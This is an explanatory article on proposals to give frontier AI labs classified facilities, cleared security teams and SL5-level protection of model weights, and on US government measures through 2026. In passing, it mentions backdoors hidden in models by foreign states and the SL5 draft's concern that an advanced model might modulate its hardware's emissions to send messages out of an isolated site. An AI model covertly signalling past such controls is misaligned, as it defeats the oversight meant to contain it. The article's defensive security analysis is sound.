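# Classified facilities and cleared security teams inside frontier AI labs

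## What are classified facilities and cleared teams?

A classified facility is a room or building that the US government has approved for handling state secrets. A cleared team is a group of people whom the government has approved to see those secrets. Defense contractors routinely work with both. Frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) developed as commercial research and software firms. Some security researchers and policy groups now want them to adopt at least some of the contractors' arrangements to prevent foreign states from stealing or sabotaging their models.

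### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, focuses on the weights because a thief who copies that one file gets the result of all the spending on training. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The thief would still need the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the file, and computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Early models from Meta and Mistral have already leaked permanently onto the internet, according to RAND, though not through any known state operation.

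A state that steals a model gains more than the money it saves. The developer can monitor what customers do with a model and cut them off, but it can't do either with a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, that the thief can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. She added sabotage as another motive, which remains even if a rival state has caught up and no longer needs to steal. Someone who corrupts the training data or the model slowly enough that nobody notices can delay a competitor by months at a critical moment.

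Besides the weights, the techniques and design know-how behind the models are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), deals with these. A stolen weight file gives a thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method gives him a way to build better models for years, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The method is also far easier to steal, since a few lines of code or an overheard phone call may be enough.

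### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also supplied the scale that most of this debate uses. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and describes the protection needed against each. The resulting security levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker to stop | Size of the operation | Some measures new at this level |
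|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but much more access | Insider-threat program, narrow software interfaces to the weights |
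| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone |

SL5 differs from SL4 as much in the priority an attacker gives the target as in the attacker's skill. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type. So a lab needs SL5 only if some government wants its models more than nearly any other target.

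RAND's claims get weaker toward the top of the scale. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it faces, while an SL5 system is one about which someone could plausibly claim the same. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The roughly thirty experts RAND interviewed for the scale largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are best read as informed judgment, since nobody has built such a system for a frontier model and observed how it performs against a state attack.

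Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some were well behind. She stressed that the estimate was her own and that no lab publishes its security level.

### Clearances, need to know and compartments

The US government classifies information by the harm its disclosure would do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. RAND's levels sound similar but have no legal connection to these.

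A personnel clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a specific person may see information up to one of these levels. To see any particular document, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their current work requires it.

Agencies further restrict some intelligence, above all material that would reveal how they obtained it. They divide this sensitive compartmented information (SCI) into compartments and admit people to each one by name, whatever clearance they already hold. The common shorthand "TS/SCI" means a Top Secret clearance plus eligibility for such compartments, but an eligible engineer still needs to be admitted to a compartment before she can see what it contains. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets out who is eligible in a separate directive, *Personnel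 Security Standards and Procedures Governing Eligibility for Access* (2008).

Companies also need approval, called a facility clearance, to have access to classified information. The government grants it after looking at matters such as who owns and runs the company. The name is misleading because the clearance applies to the company rather than a building, so a company can hold one without having any secure rooms.

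### What a SCIF is

A sensitive compartmented information (SCI) facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), is a secure room for compartmented intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ODNI, 2010), allows people to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF.

A companion document, ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), covers the construction. The perimeter includes the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, windows and doors, and it has to resist both break-ins and intruders who try to leave no trace. Any damage must be visible, including a hole cut above a false ceiling or below a raised floor, so builders have to extend the solid construction into those spaces. Rooms where people will discuss secrets aloud also need soundproofing so that people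 outside don't accidentally overhear.

During working hours, entry can be controlled by an automated system that combines two checks, such as a badge and a PIN, or in a small office by someone who recognizes everybody. ODNI accepts neither for securing an empty SCIF. Alarms have to detect anyone who gets in or tries to, and they are useful only if someone responds in time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that borrows the SCIF rules for AI labs, gives the permitted response time as five minutes where secret material lies open in the room and fifteen where staff lock it in approved containers.

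Two further precautions concern electronics. Computers and cables give off faint signals from which an eavesdropper may reconstruct the data, a problem the government calls TEMPEST. A certified specialist decides whether a room needs shielding against it, preferably before construction, since adding shielding afterwards costs much more. The other precaution is a ban on devices such as phones, watches and laptops. These can record, transmit and connect to other systems, so an attacker who controls one has a way into the room. A radio transmitter may be allowed in as an exception if a competent authority finds the risk low and the responsible official agrees.

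Many of the rooms covered by the 2010 standard are closer to a well-built, windowless office than to the bunkers in popular accounts. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes thick concrete walls, armed guards and underground buildings. Some SCIFs may well look like that, but the standard doesn't generally require any of these features.

Such an office becomes a SCIF through accreditation, in which the head of an intelligence agency, or an official acting for that head, formally accepts that the room meets the standard. Planning has to begin with that official's sponsorship, so a company cannot build a SCIF on its own initiative and apply afterwards. According to ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016), the official or a delegate inspects the finished room and reviews its construction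 records, operating procedures and emergency plans. The accreditation letter states what is allowed in the room, such as whether papers may stay out overnight and whether people may discuss secrets there or only read them. The room is re-evaluated at least every five years, and major alterations require a new accreditation.

Once one agency has accredited a SCIF without waivers, other agencies must accept the accreditation, but a second agency still needs an agreement with the first to use the room. When the SCIF belongs to a contractor, each contracting effort needs its own agreement with an end date. People who share a SCIF but don't have access to the same compartments must be kept from seeing or overhearing each other's material, sometimes with a separate reading room inside.

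### Two purposes that are easy to confuse

The whole apparatus exists to protect the government's secrets. An AI lab could want it for that reason, or for quite another.

If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has recruited a contractor at a lab's data center, or has found a flaw in equipment the lab uses, the report may be classified because it would reveal how the agency found out. Unless someone at the lab has the right clearance and a SCIF to meet in, the agency may have to give a vaguer warning or none at all. Clearance and a SCIF let the lab receive secrets, but they don't directly protect the weights, which stay on the same servers behind the same logins.

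The other purpose is to protect the lab's own secrets with methods the government developed to protect its own. Weights are ordinarily trade secrets, not classified information (the government's power to classify private work has legal limits), so a lab can build secure rooms and vet its staff without any agency's permission. Thiergart and colleagues propose such a scheme, adapted from much of Directive 705. The lab's protected models and secrets take the place of classified information, its chief security officer or a site security manager accredits the rooms, and in-house vetting replaces government clearance. An agency could not send compartmented reports to a room approved this way, even if its construction matched a SCIF's.

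Access to classified information and classified-level protection for model weights are easy to confuse because the same documents tend to ask for both. RAND's SL5 list includes protection "equivalent to that required for" TS/SCI, which describes how strong the protection should be and does not make the weights SCI. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, calls for faster clearances so that key industry staff can receive classified threat information. It also calls for highly secure data centers for the models, and a government could grant either request and refuse the other.

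### The two designs

The small cleared team is the modest design, and it answers the first request. A few members of a lab's security staff obtain clearances and have access to a SCIF, on the lab's premises or elsewhere, while the rest of the company works as before. Ideally they also have a standing liaison, which is a permanent, named channel to intelligence or counterintelligence agencies, so that they don't depend on occasional briefings. They have to act on what they hear without repeating it, which is awkward. For example, they may tell uncleared engineers to replace a piece of equipment, but perhaps not why. Any benefit to the security of the weights therefore comes indirectly, through better decisions about ordinary defenses.

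The ambitious design is the closed development site, where a lab trains and stores its frontier models in a guarded, isolated facility that only vetted staff may enter. It serves the second purpose, and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes it in the most detail. The site's network has no outside connection, and all the equipment on it sits in "Red Zones", windowless areas built on the SCIF pattern, with interlocking double doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Only people with the highest in-house vetting may enter unescorted, and they must be there in pairs. A smaller enclosure inside holds the machines that handle the weights directly. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs.

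A physical cap on outgoing data protects this inner enclosure if all other defenses fail. At an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to leave. The cap would also slow the lab's own transfers, so the lab would have to move large files between sites on encrypted drives.

How much of the company would work inside is less settled than either name suggests. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 does not mean putting a whole organization in a SCIF, since most lab work needs no direct access to a frontier model's full weights. That seems right if only the weights need protection, but the draft standard also covers research and software that could help a rival build comparable models. It requires any system with network access to such material to be in a Red Zone, even in remote offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect protecting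 ideas to restrict daily work more broadly than protecting a file, including researchers' travel and conversations. Protecting ideas as well as weights could therefore expand the site from a small group to most of the research staff.

The designs can also overlap. A closed site might contain an accredited SCIF for briefings. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a top intelligence service, or whether their site would need government help with personnel.

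### Selling models to agencies is something else

Labs can also supply models to government agencies for use on classified networks. The secrets involved are the customer's, namely the documents officials give the model and the answers they get back. This arrangement is easy to mistake for one of the designs above because it also requires secure rooms and cleared employees. The lab's staff may need clearances to install or maintain the system, but those clearances are for the contract, and a need to know about one agency's software does not entitle staff to intelligence about who is trying to hack the lab.

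Selling a model to an agency also does not protect the weights the lab keeps. RAND treats a model that another organization runs on its own premises as a separate environment to secure, alongside training, research, internal use and the public service. If the agency runs its own copy, that copy may be very well defended while the original stays on the lab's ordinary servers, and there is one more copy to guard.

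## Who wants them inside AI labs, and what do they ask for?

Most people who want classified facilities or cleared security teams inside AI labs worry that a private company cannot hold off a determined foreign intelligence service by itself. They include a former OpenAI researcher, security specialists, think tanks and at least one lab, and they ask for quite different things. Some want a few lab employees to receive classified warnings. Others want frontier research moved to guarded sites, and one recent proposal would put the classified rooms outside the labs.

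### The first calls, in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says the essay took the idea of a government "Manhattan Project" for AI from Silicon Valley talk to the mainstream.

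Harris and Harris summarize Aschenbrenner as arguing that AI was improving fast enough for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task) to arrive before 2030. AI systems would do a growing share of the research, which would speed it up further. National security officials would eventually see what was at stake after a startling demonstration, an accident or an attack. Proposals that sounded outrageous in 2024, from locking down the labs to nationalizing them, would then reach the president. Harris and Harris conclude from this forecast that someone should work out the plans beforehand, because officials will recognize the need for security suddenly, while secure buildings and hardware take years.

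Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, made a much smaller request in a post on the forum LessWrong. They proposed reading rooms modeled on SCIFs for outside auditors, who check a lab's models for flaws and dangerous abilities. An auditor would give up her phone at the door, have full access inside, and carry no paper or drives in or out. The three argued that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers do shallow work and find it almost impossible to research the model's inner workings. Yet a lab that hands over the weights risks a leak, as happened to Meta and Mistral.

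As a milder alternative, they suggested laptops that have no USB, printer or display ports and do little more than log the user in and connect to the company's research system. An auditor could still copy what she sees, but only as fast as she can read and type. The company could also lock the laptop remotely if she behaved oddly.

Neither idea involves clearances or the intelligence agencies. Volkov and colleagues thought the rooms would easily justify their cost if they were in AI hubs and universities, some of which already have SCIFs. But they left that calculation for later work, and they didn't know whether an auditor working in one would lose a fifth or nine tenths of her output. They also admitted that their examples were imperfect, since neither leak came from an audit.

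### Secret warnings, and people who may hear them

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6 with a list of security measures, two of which amount to a request for the small cleared team. It asked the government to "establish classified and unclassified communication channels" between frontier labs and the intelligence agencies, and to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration".

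Labs and agencies would use the channels to share warnings about hackers and what they know about malicious use of AI models, especially by foreign actors. They would also work together to track what adversaries' own AI can do. Anthropic compared the channels to the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that companies in other critical industries use to share information about threats.

Its main reason was that model theft could undo American export controls. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow the development of powerful AI there, but whoever steals a finished model gets what the chips would have been used to make.

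Anthropic wanted the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write new physical security standards for the computer clusters that train and run models. It also wanted the government to encourage better security through its purchasing rules and to study what stricter requirements might suit highly autonomous models. It did not ask for secure rooms at the labs.

It is unclear what the requested clearances are for. The request appears in the list on protecting labs, but cleared staff would also be useful for Anthropic's business with government agencies. The company sells to them and used the same submission to urge them to adopt AI much faster.

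OpenAI sent its own proposals a week later, which Lehane (2025) opened with President Trump's stated policy of sustaining American dominance in AI.

Harris and Harris, who run the firm Gladstone AI, also prioritized intelligence. They recommended that the government brief labs on threats regularly and find a way to declassify useful information quickly. Quick declassification could do more good than extra clearances, because a declassified warning can reach every engineer who needs it, not just the few with clearance.

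They also wanted information to flow from labs to the government, with national security officials able to talk directly to technical researchers, including whistleblowers, without going through executives or policy staff. Their contacts had repeatedly told them that some labs filter what they tell the government. A lab that wants a standing liaison for its own protection may be less keen on one that gives officials direct access to its researchers.

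Nevo's plan for a security sprint, published in 2025 by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), includes a more developed version of the same service. Intelligence agencies would collect information specifically on attempts to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems, and would issue regular and emergency reports. Lab employees would know whom to contact in government if someone threatened them or they noticed something suspicious. Employees who could undermine an important system on their own might eventually receive special protection.

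### Moving the work to guarded sites

Harris and Harris ask for much more than briefings. They spent a year studying how a government-backed project to build superintelligence might work, and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. One former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable weights. He said managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

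Outsiders can't check most of this because the sources are largely anonymous and the published copy has passages blacked out. "Almost certainly" is a judgment that Harris and Harris share with some former officials, not a documented count of break-ins.

Harris and Harris propose moving the project's research, including algorithm work, to new buildings far from densely populated areas. In a city, spies can hide surveillance behind ordinary businesses and pick up conversations with laser microphones and similar devices. Harris and Harris accept that researchers used to San Francisco may not want to move, but they expect many of the best to go anyway, because these researchers see the work as a calling and would hate to be left behind.

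Everyone on the project would need vetting, and Harris and Harris consider the existing Top Secret process too slow and too narrow. They report that it doesn't check dark-web data, advertising identifiers or foreign-language sources, and that it may miss a criminal record in one county after a person moves to another. They suggest that private firms could run a better process and that an executive order could make the results count in decisions about access. The order would also protect labs from lawsuits over dismissing anyone who failed. Monitoring would continue after hiring and could extend to private phones and laptops. Because many leading researchers come from abroad, Harris and Harris would also greatly expand an existing program that gives selected foreigners limited access.

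Under their proposal, private investors would keep paying to develop better AI and would receive a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping the AI under control, because investors have too little reason to. They thought the Department of Energy was the most likely supervisor, but most of the specialists they consulted doubted that any department could run the project day to day.

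Some of their measures don't depend on a national project. They want the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect government systems, to work directly with every frontier lab and test the labs' defenses by trying to break in.

IFP's plan leads to similar facilities in smaller steps. Government departments would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether they could convert existing sites. Small pilot sites would come next, and would run finished models but not train them. These sites could handle sensitive government work, and could also house a model that a lab recognizes as important only after training it. Full-scale centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

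Two agencies would develop staff screening: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most government background investigations. The screening might require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for them. Every three months, teams from the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state would, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' login details.

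The case for public money is that poor security at an AI developer can harm the public more than it harms the developer. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't fall in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't. This is a good argument for subsidies or common rules, but not by itself for government ownership of the buildings.

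Nevo leaves open whether companies would have to use the tools. The aim is to have them ready in case a model proves important enough to need them. The government could then require their use, reward it or leave the choice to the companies. Preparing the tools need not slow research, as the plan points out, though using them probably would.

### What the SL5 draft would require of a lab

Thiergart and colleagues want the same option, but their draft standard of March 2026 would have labs build most of it themselves. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded a year earlier. About 100 people from labs, government and data center companies take part in its technical work. The task force wants labs to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching it on within six months of deciding to. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security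 and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others. They don't necessarily endorse all of it, so their names are evidence of interest but not of a commitment by either company.

The draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to handing over its AI research to AI systems. Such a lab would get more of its value from internal research and less from serving customers, which may make an isolated network easier to accept. The draft is written as a supplement to NIST's existing catalog of security controls. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips.

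A lab that worries only about theft of its model weights and the cryptographic keys protecting them may need fewer of the SCIF rules than one that also worries about sabotage, stolen research ideas or AI systems acting on their own. A Red Zone must be shielded against stray signals. It has separate power equipment, so that no one can infer activity from the electricity supply, and all its devices are connected by cable. Any window required by safety codes must stay shut and be shielded.

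Machines that process protected models also sit in shielded racks, which must cut the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The racks guard against eavesdroppers. Thiergart and colleagues also mention the risk that an advanced model might vary its own hardware's emissions to send messages out.

Data moving between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one alone wouldn't expose the data. Each inner enclosure for the weights must fit in a single facility. Together with the cap on outgoing data, this requirement could prevent a lab from training one model across distant data centers. Thiergart and colleagues list the problem as unsolved and invite suggestions.

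They propose five sensitivity levels for staff, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The lab assigns a level to every job and reviews it at least once a year. All employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long questionnaire for government clearance applicants. The lab may use only sources lawfully open to a private company. For the top two levels, it also interviews the employee and their references.

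Obligations increase with the level. People at the two lowest levels sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept monitoring. SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and limits on second jobs, SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves. The lab repeats its screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. An insider-threat program with security, personnel and legal staff can lead to someone's access being suspended if warning signs appear.

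The draft's rules on escorts and working in pairs mean that a repair by an outside technician could occupy two custodians until it ends. Even an engineer at SenL-4 counts as a visitor. Two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, must also approve critical operations on the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest version of a clearance program that private companies can feasibly run, but they don't claim that it is strong enough. They write that a lab may need government help with vetting, which it could get through contracts for classified work, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers.

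### What a panel of experts put first

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) aimed to identify which security measures deserve attention first. It drew on more than 20 experts at separate stages. Five of the 30 people invited to initial interviews took part, and their interviews informed a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and rated each project's importance from one to five. Seven more estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the serious efforts already under way.

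They calculated cost-effectiveness as average importance divided by average effort, then divided the result by the number of existing efforts plus one. Before averaging, they converted the importance ratings of one to five into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions that participants had received. This makes a single top rating worth ten ratings of four. With so few people voting, two or three enthusiasts could greatly raise a project's score.

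Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Public-private partnerships ranked sixth for importance but were not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Background checks with government support ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and were not in the top ten for importance. A national strategy for deterring attacks on AI ranked first for importance, and an online collection of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

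These results are weak evidence of support for SCIFs or clearances. Much of the information sharing that Gekker and colleagues describe is unclassified, such as incident reports passed between companies, and they list classified intelligence under partnerships. That heading also includes government funding, secure computing sites and joint research, so an expert who rated it highly may have mostly wanted the funding. The background checks may have ranked where they did partly because of a lack of competing projects, since the formula halves a project's score once one other effort exists. The panel did not rank the detailed recommendations, which individual specialists wrote.

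Those recommendations include two options for vetting. The government could extend its national security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could carry out tailored investigations that borrow parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Tailored investigations might catch some of the same spies, but they wouldn't entitle anyone to see classified warnings. Gekker and colleagues also suggest helping labs to obtain facility clearances through DCSA and to hire the specialist security officers who maintain them. They warn that excessive restrictions could slow research and put off talented people.

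In their recommendation on partnerships, they estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three years with private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies. Five years from 2026 is 2031, which is later than the task force's goal of 2028 or 2029, so either some of the work already done counts toward the five years or the task force is optimistic.

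The dates reflect a disagreement about who can do the work. Gekker and colleagues argue that private firms alone cannot provide the isolated facilities or counterintelligence support that SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs build such facilities, and their serious doubts are mainly about vetting. If Gekker and colleagues are right, a lab that followed only the draft would fall short of SL5 however much it spent. Gekker and colleagues therefore want government and companies to share the costs through grants, tax incentives or purchasing commitments, with mandates where necessary.

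Three members of the team, Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to frontier labs and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it and own shares. According to the paper's disclosure, the recommendations on public-private partnerships, audits, security testing and standards could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another team member, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for overseeing AI agents and could gain from the recommendations on that subject. RAND, which employs several of the others, asked independent reviewers to look specifically for bias. The disclosure doesn't link background checks to anyone's business, so the conflict of interest is less relevant to background checks than to partnerships.

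The proposals are also not fully independent of one another. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 report, wrote the IFP plan and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Omer Nevo and Gekker both contributed to the SL5 draft. The agreement among these documents that SL5 needs secure facilities and better vetting therefore partly reflects the judgment of one small group of specialists.

### A shared center outside the labs

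The latest full proposal is for an AI Threat Fusion Center, which Hersman (2026) proposed in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks on July 15, 2026. Hersman is a researcher at GovAI and formerly led the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. She is mainly concerned that hostile states or groups will use AI to develop such weapons, especially biological ones, whether or not anyone steals a model.

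Hersman wrote after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. The company considered the flaw behind the decision narrow, and restored access at the end of the month. Hersman blamed the confusion partly on the lack of shared facts and regular procedures. Officials and companies were improvising the rules, and she expected worse if the next alarm was about biology, where the relevant intelligence is highly classified and there is no established channel to industry.

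The center would be a permanent body where agencies and companies exchange classified information. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous requests and answers, new model abilities and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The agencies would supply intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do, to help labs design their safeguards. The center would also test frontier models against classified threats.

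It would have its own secure rooms and classified computers, so the labs might not need their own. Hersman expects clearances for private staff to stay slow and available only to US citizens, so she would rely on a small core of cleared experts and give other people one-time briefings on specific matters when necessary. Everyone else would receive reports with the most secret parts removed. She thinks spreading sensitive intelligence widely inside the labs is neither realistic nor appropriate, especially where foreign nationals work.

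Whether labs take part would depend on their incentives. A lab that reports a dangerous finding today may break export control law if the details could help someone build a weapon, so staying silent is often safer. Competing labs that pool information may also run into antitrust law. Hersman would offer legal protection to companies that share in good faith, and would bar officials from using what they learn for punishment or law enforcement. Government and companies would both sit on the center's governing body and share the costs and staffing. Some of the protection from export control law may need an act of Congress. Hersman does not settle which agency would house the center, although she calls that a task for the first day.

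Hersman cites related proposals from three research organizations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for information on AI risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security favor sharing more information with AI companies.

Better communication between labs and the government has the widest support of these proposals. Agreement on secure rooms is much weaker, and even their supporters want them for different people and in different places.

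| Proposal | Secure rooms | Staff | Link to the agencies | Who pays | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkov and colleagues | SCIF-style reading rooms for outside auditors | No vetting scheme | None | Undecided | Yes |
| Harris and Harris | New research sites far from cities | New vetting process for everyone on a national project | Regular threat briefings; NSA tests of lab defenses | Government for security, investors for better AI | Vetting compulsory within the project |
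| Anthropic | None requested for labs | Faster clearances for industry professionals | Classified and unclassified channels | Unspecified | Yes, with purchasing incentives |
| IFP | Government-owned SL5 data centers | Government-designed screening; faster clearances for key staff | Regular and emergency threat reports; quarterly test attacks | Mostly government | Left open |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Red Zones that the lab accredits itself | Five levels of private vetting | Possible help with vetting | The lab, by implication | Yes |
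| Gekker and colleagues | Secure computing sites, perhaps with the Department of Energy | Clearances or tailored investigations | Classified threat intelligence; government test attacks | Shared | Incentives first, mandates where necessary |
| Hersman | In a shared center outside the labs | Small core of cleared US citizens | Permanent two-way classified exchange | Shared | Yes, with legal protections |

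## What has the US government done so far?

The US government has offered to help frontier labs protect their models and has arranged to test those models, partly in classified settings. It has not publicly promised the labs security clearances or SCIFs, but several of these measures give them new reasons to want cleared staff.

| Date | Measure | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Government help with developers' security; secure data centers for agencies |
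| December 2025 | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 | Security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements with three AI companies | Government tests of models before and after release |
| May 2026 | Pentagon agreements with eight AI companies | Commercial AI on classified networks |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of models' hacking ability |
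| June 5, 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) | Faster use of AI by agencies; security partnerships with willing companies |
| October 4, 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Coordination of federal dealings with AI companies and other groups |

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration first set out its position in *America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025, about four months after Anthropic and OpenAI sent in their requests.

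In one recommendation, the White House called on the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" on protecting their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. CAISI is the part of NIST that tests AI models.

The mention of insiders is the most relevant to clearances. A lab can hire consultants to look for weaknesses in its network, but it can rarely find out by itself that a foreign intelligence service has approached one of its engineers. Help with insiders therefore suggests either government vetting or warnings based on intelligence. The White House didn't specify either, and it gave the agencies no deadline or list of services for this task. It also didn't mention clearances or secure rooms for the companies.

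The plan's strongest language on security is about the government's own computers. The White House wrote that high-security data centers "for Military and Intelligence Community Usage" must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", because agencies would probably use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data. That requirement is close to RAND's definition of SL5. The White House also recommended new technical standards for these centers and wider agency use of "classified compute environments", meaning computer systems approved for secret data.

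Labs might still benefit, because industry would help write the standards and any company could build to them. Anthropic had asked for something similar when it proposed that NIST write physical security standards for training clusters. But a data center that runs finished models for intelligence analysts is easier to secure than one where researchers train new models, because the researchers constantly change their code and need to move large amounts of data. A standard written for the first kind of center may not suit the second well.

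The plan also included an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under DHS, to spread warnings about AI security "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Those sectors include power companies and banks, many of which use AI but don't develop it. The White House didn't describe the center as a warning service for labs or say whether it would handle classified reports. It also wanted agencies to tell the private sector, where appropriate, about AI vulnerabilities they already knew of. If one of these vulnerabilities affected software that labs use, a lab could get a useful warning without cleared staff.

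### A purchasing rule from Congress

Congress has instead used the Pentagon's buying power. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 (section 1627 in the Senate's bill), which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework has to address insider threats, supply chain risks, tampering and theft, and the Pentagon is supposed to turn it into requirements for contractors.

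This gives Congress's provision more force than the Action Plan's offer of collaboration, but only over companies that want Pentagon business.

If the Pentagon's requirements under the provision cover only the copy of a model that it buys, the lab's original will be no safer. Requirements that also cover the systems where the lab develops and stores its most valuable models could push the lab toward some of the measures in the SL5 draft. Either way, the provision imposes security duties on contractors but doesn't entitle their security staff to classified warnings.

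### What NSPM-11 offers the labs

Trump made a more detailed offer on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Most of the memorandum is about getting AI into the military and the intelligence agencies faster. Government Executive (2026) reported a growing view inside the White House that the agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly while rivals such as China tried to build their own.

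In Section 4(c), Trump gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. They are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. The officials are to work through the NSA's AI Security Center.

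The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint "red-team" exercises, in which friendly experts play the attacker
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support similar to what defense contractors get.

This comes much closer than the Action Plan to what Nevo, Harris and Harris, and others have asked for, but it is still only an offer. The officials must develop partnerships, though companies can decline, and the word "may" lets the officials choose which services to provide. The memorandum also contains the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a lab can ask for help with vetting but cannot insist on it.

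Trump did not mention clearances or classified rooms on company premises. Three of the services could involve clearances or such rooms, depending on how the agencies interpret those services.

Help with vetting might mean checking names against intelligence files, running the kind of tailored investigation that Gekker and colleagues suggested, or helping an employee get a full clearance. The memorandum doesn't mention DCSA, but the agency is part of the Secretary of War's department, so he could have it run background investigations.

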